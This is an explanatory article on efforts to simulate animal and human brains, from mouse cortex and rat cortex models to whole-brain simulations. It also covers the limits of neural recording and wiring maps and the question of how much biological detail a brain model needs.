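In 2020, the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of a column of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team estimated the connections from many experiments and adjusted them until the neurons fired at realistic rates. Independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about how the cortex is wired. But a later study found that the model's pattern of electric currents across the layers was wrong. The researchers improved the pattern by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other regions. So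 a model can match the firing rates of real neurons even when its circuit is wrong.

In November 2025 the institute and its Japanese partners described a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. It showed that a computer can run a detailed model of that size. But nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team used data on cell types and on links between regions to estimate how individual neurons connect.

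### As many neurons as a human brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed simulations of rodent brains. In a 2009 talk, he said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The project's largest published model, from 2024, covers part of a rat's cortex. It has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's whole brain, and 14.2 billion synapses.

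Blue Brain's researchers measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of many types of neuron, but they had no map of the connections between them. They placed simulated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected those whose branches came close together, and removed connections until the density of synapses was realistic. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex, and it reproduced the results of several experiments. One of the tests simulated whisker movement, although the model was meant to represent a region that does not specialise in whiskers.

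The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method produces a brain that is only statistically realistic. Matching recorded activity does not rule this out, because different wiring can produce the same activity. For example, a neuron receives the same total input from ten synapses of strength 2 as from twenty of strength 1.

Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. It was to last ten years and cost about a billion euros, and its best-known aim was to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised its narrow focus and its management. In March 2015 a mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt agreed with much of the criticism. It found that the project had raised unrealistic expectations, and recommended new management and a greater focus on tools that other scientists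 could use.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, after spending about 600 million euros, without simulating a human brain cell by cell. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a computing service for neuroscientists, brain-inspired computers, and models of individual patients' brains that may help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. These results are valuable, but they don't show whether the original aim was possible, because the project changed course and never had the data that aim required.

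Other groups have since run models with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2021 Japanese researchers used 68 billion simulated neurons to model a cerebellum, the part of the brain that holds most of its neurons. The computer took nearly ten minutes to simulate one second of activity. The simulation produced realistic firing during a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene.

A Chinese team's Digital Twin Brain simulates 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors and took one to two minutes to simulate each second. The team had no map of individual connections, so they used brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. From the scans, they estimated how many neurons each cube contains and how likely it is to connect to others, and the program generated individual connections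 to match these estimates.

The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of people who were looking at pictures and judging them. The correlation with the scans was 0.75 across the cortex. But the scans give only one signal for each cube, and a huge number of different arrangements of two million neurons could produce the same signal. The model has as many neurons as a human brain, but its match with the scans doesn't show that it reproduces any individual neuron.

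These simulations show that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to running as many very simple neurons as a human brain has. They do not reproduce a human brain, and nobody has shown that they can hold a conversation or learn a new skill.

### What researchers still cannot measure

The table gives the state of recording and wiring in late 2025, based on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

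| Animal | Neurons | Recording of individual neurons | Wiring at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About half at once | Complete, for several worms |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80% at once, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | The top third of the brain, about ten times a second | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million, twice a second | About 0.2% of the brain |
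| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | About a millionth of the brain |

Since neurons can fire many times a second, most of these recordings miss individual spikes. They also usually require the animal's head to be still. In mammals, brain tissue scatters too much light for microscopes to resolve single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will record every neuron in a mouse's brain in the foreseeable future, let alone a human's.

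Mapping the brain's wiring is a more manageable problem, because dead tissue can be scanned slowly. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes.

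Computing is the smallest gap for simple models. A single modern graphics processor is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain made of simple neurons, but the simulation needs one to two terabytes of memory and the processor has less than a third of a terabyte.

Researchers who want to copy a mammal's brain will therefore have to infer what its neurons do from how they look, using rules learned in small animals. Rules that work for a fish may not work for a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so progress may be slow partly because so few people have tried.

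### How much detail a model needs

The fly model is the best evidence that a model can leave out a lot of biological detail. Shiu and colleagues ignored the shapes of neurons and nearly all of their chemistry, and still predicted which neurons trigger feeding or grooming. Researchers got a similar result in young zebrafish. They mapped about 3,000 neurons in one fish's brainstem and built a very simple model from the number of synapses between them. The model predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as recorded in 20 other fish.

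Some models built from a wiring map work only after modellers train the values that the map doesn't supply. In a model of the fly's motion vision, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues fixed the connections according to the map and trained the unknown strengths until the network could detect movement. Its neurons then responded selectively in many of the ways that biologists had found in real ones. The model did much worse when the researchers changed which connections excite and which inhibit.

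In the worm, by contrast, wiring was a poor guide to how signals spread. This may be because worms rely heavily on neuropeptides. But the worm test was also much harder, and a fly model might do badly on it too. Randi and colleagues measured the strength and timing of signals between thousands of pairs of neurons, while most of the fly predictions were about whether a neuron would respond or a body part would move.

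All of these successes involve quick responses in which the connections stay fixed. Human intelligence depends on learning, which changes the connections, and on moods and needs that affect the whole brain. None of the models described here has been shown to learn as the animal does, so the level of detail that is enough to reproduce a fly's feeding reflex may be too low to reproduce thought.

A good prediction also doesn't show that any particular detail in a model is necessary. The shuffled fly brain is useful because it shows what happens when one feature is wrong. Such controls are needed because, without them, the digital sphinx's realistic walk would have looked like a success for the worm's wiring.

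Few projects have agreed on a test before building their model. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests testing whether a simulated fly has the same internal sense of direction as a real one, and whether its neurons behave correctly when it is doing nothing in particular. Shiu's model would fail the second test because its neurons are silent at rest.

ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to a test fixed in advance. It contains two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish during nine tasks. Modellers train their models on eight tasks and predict the fish's brain activity in the ninth. Early models predicted the next moment fairly well but did worse further ahead. Researchers are also mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain, so modellers can then measure how much using the real connections improves the predictions.
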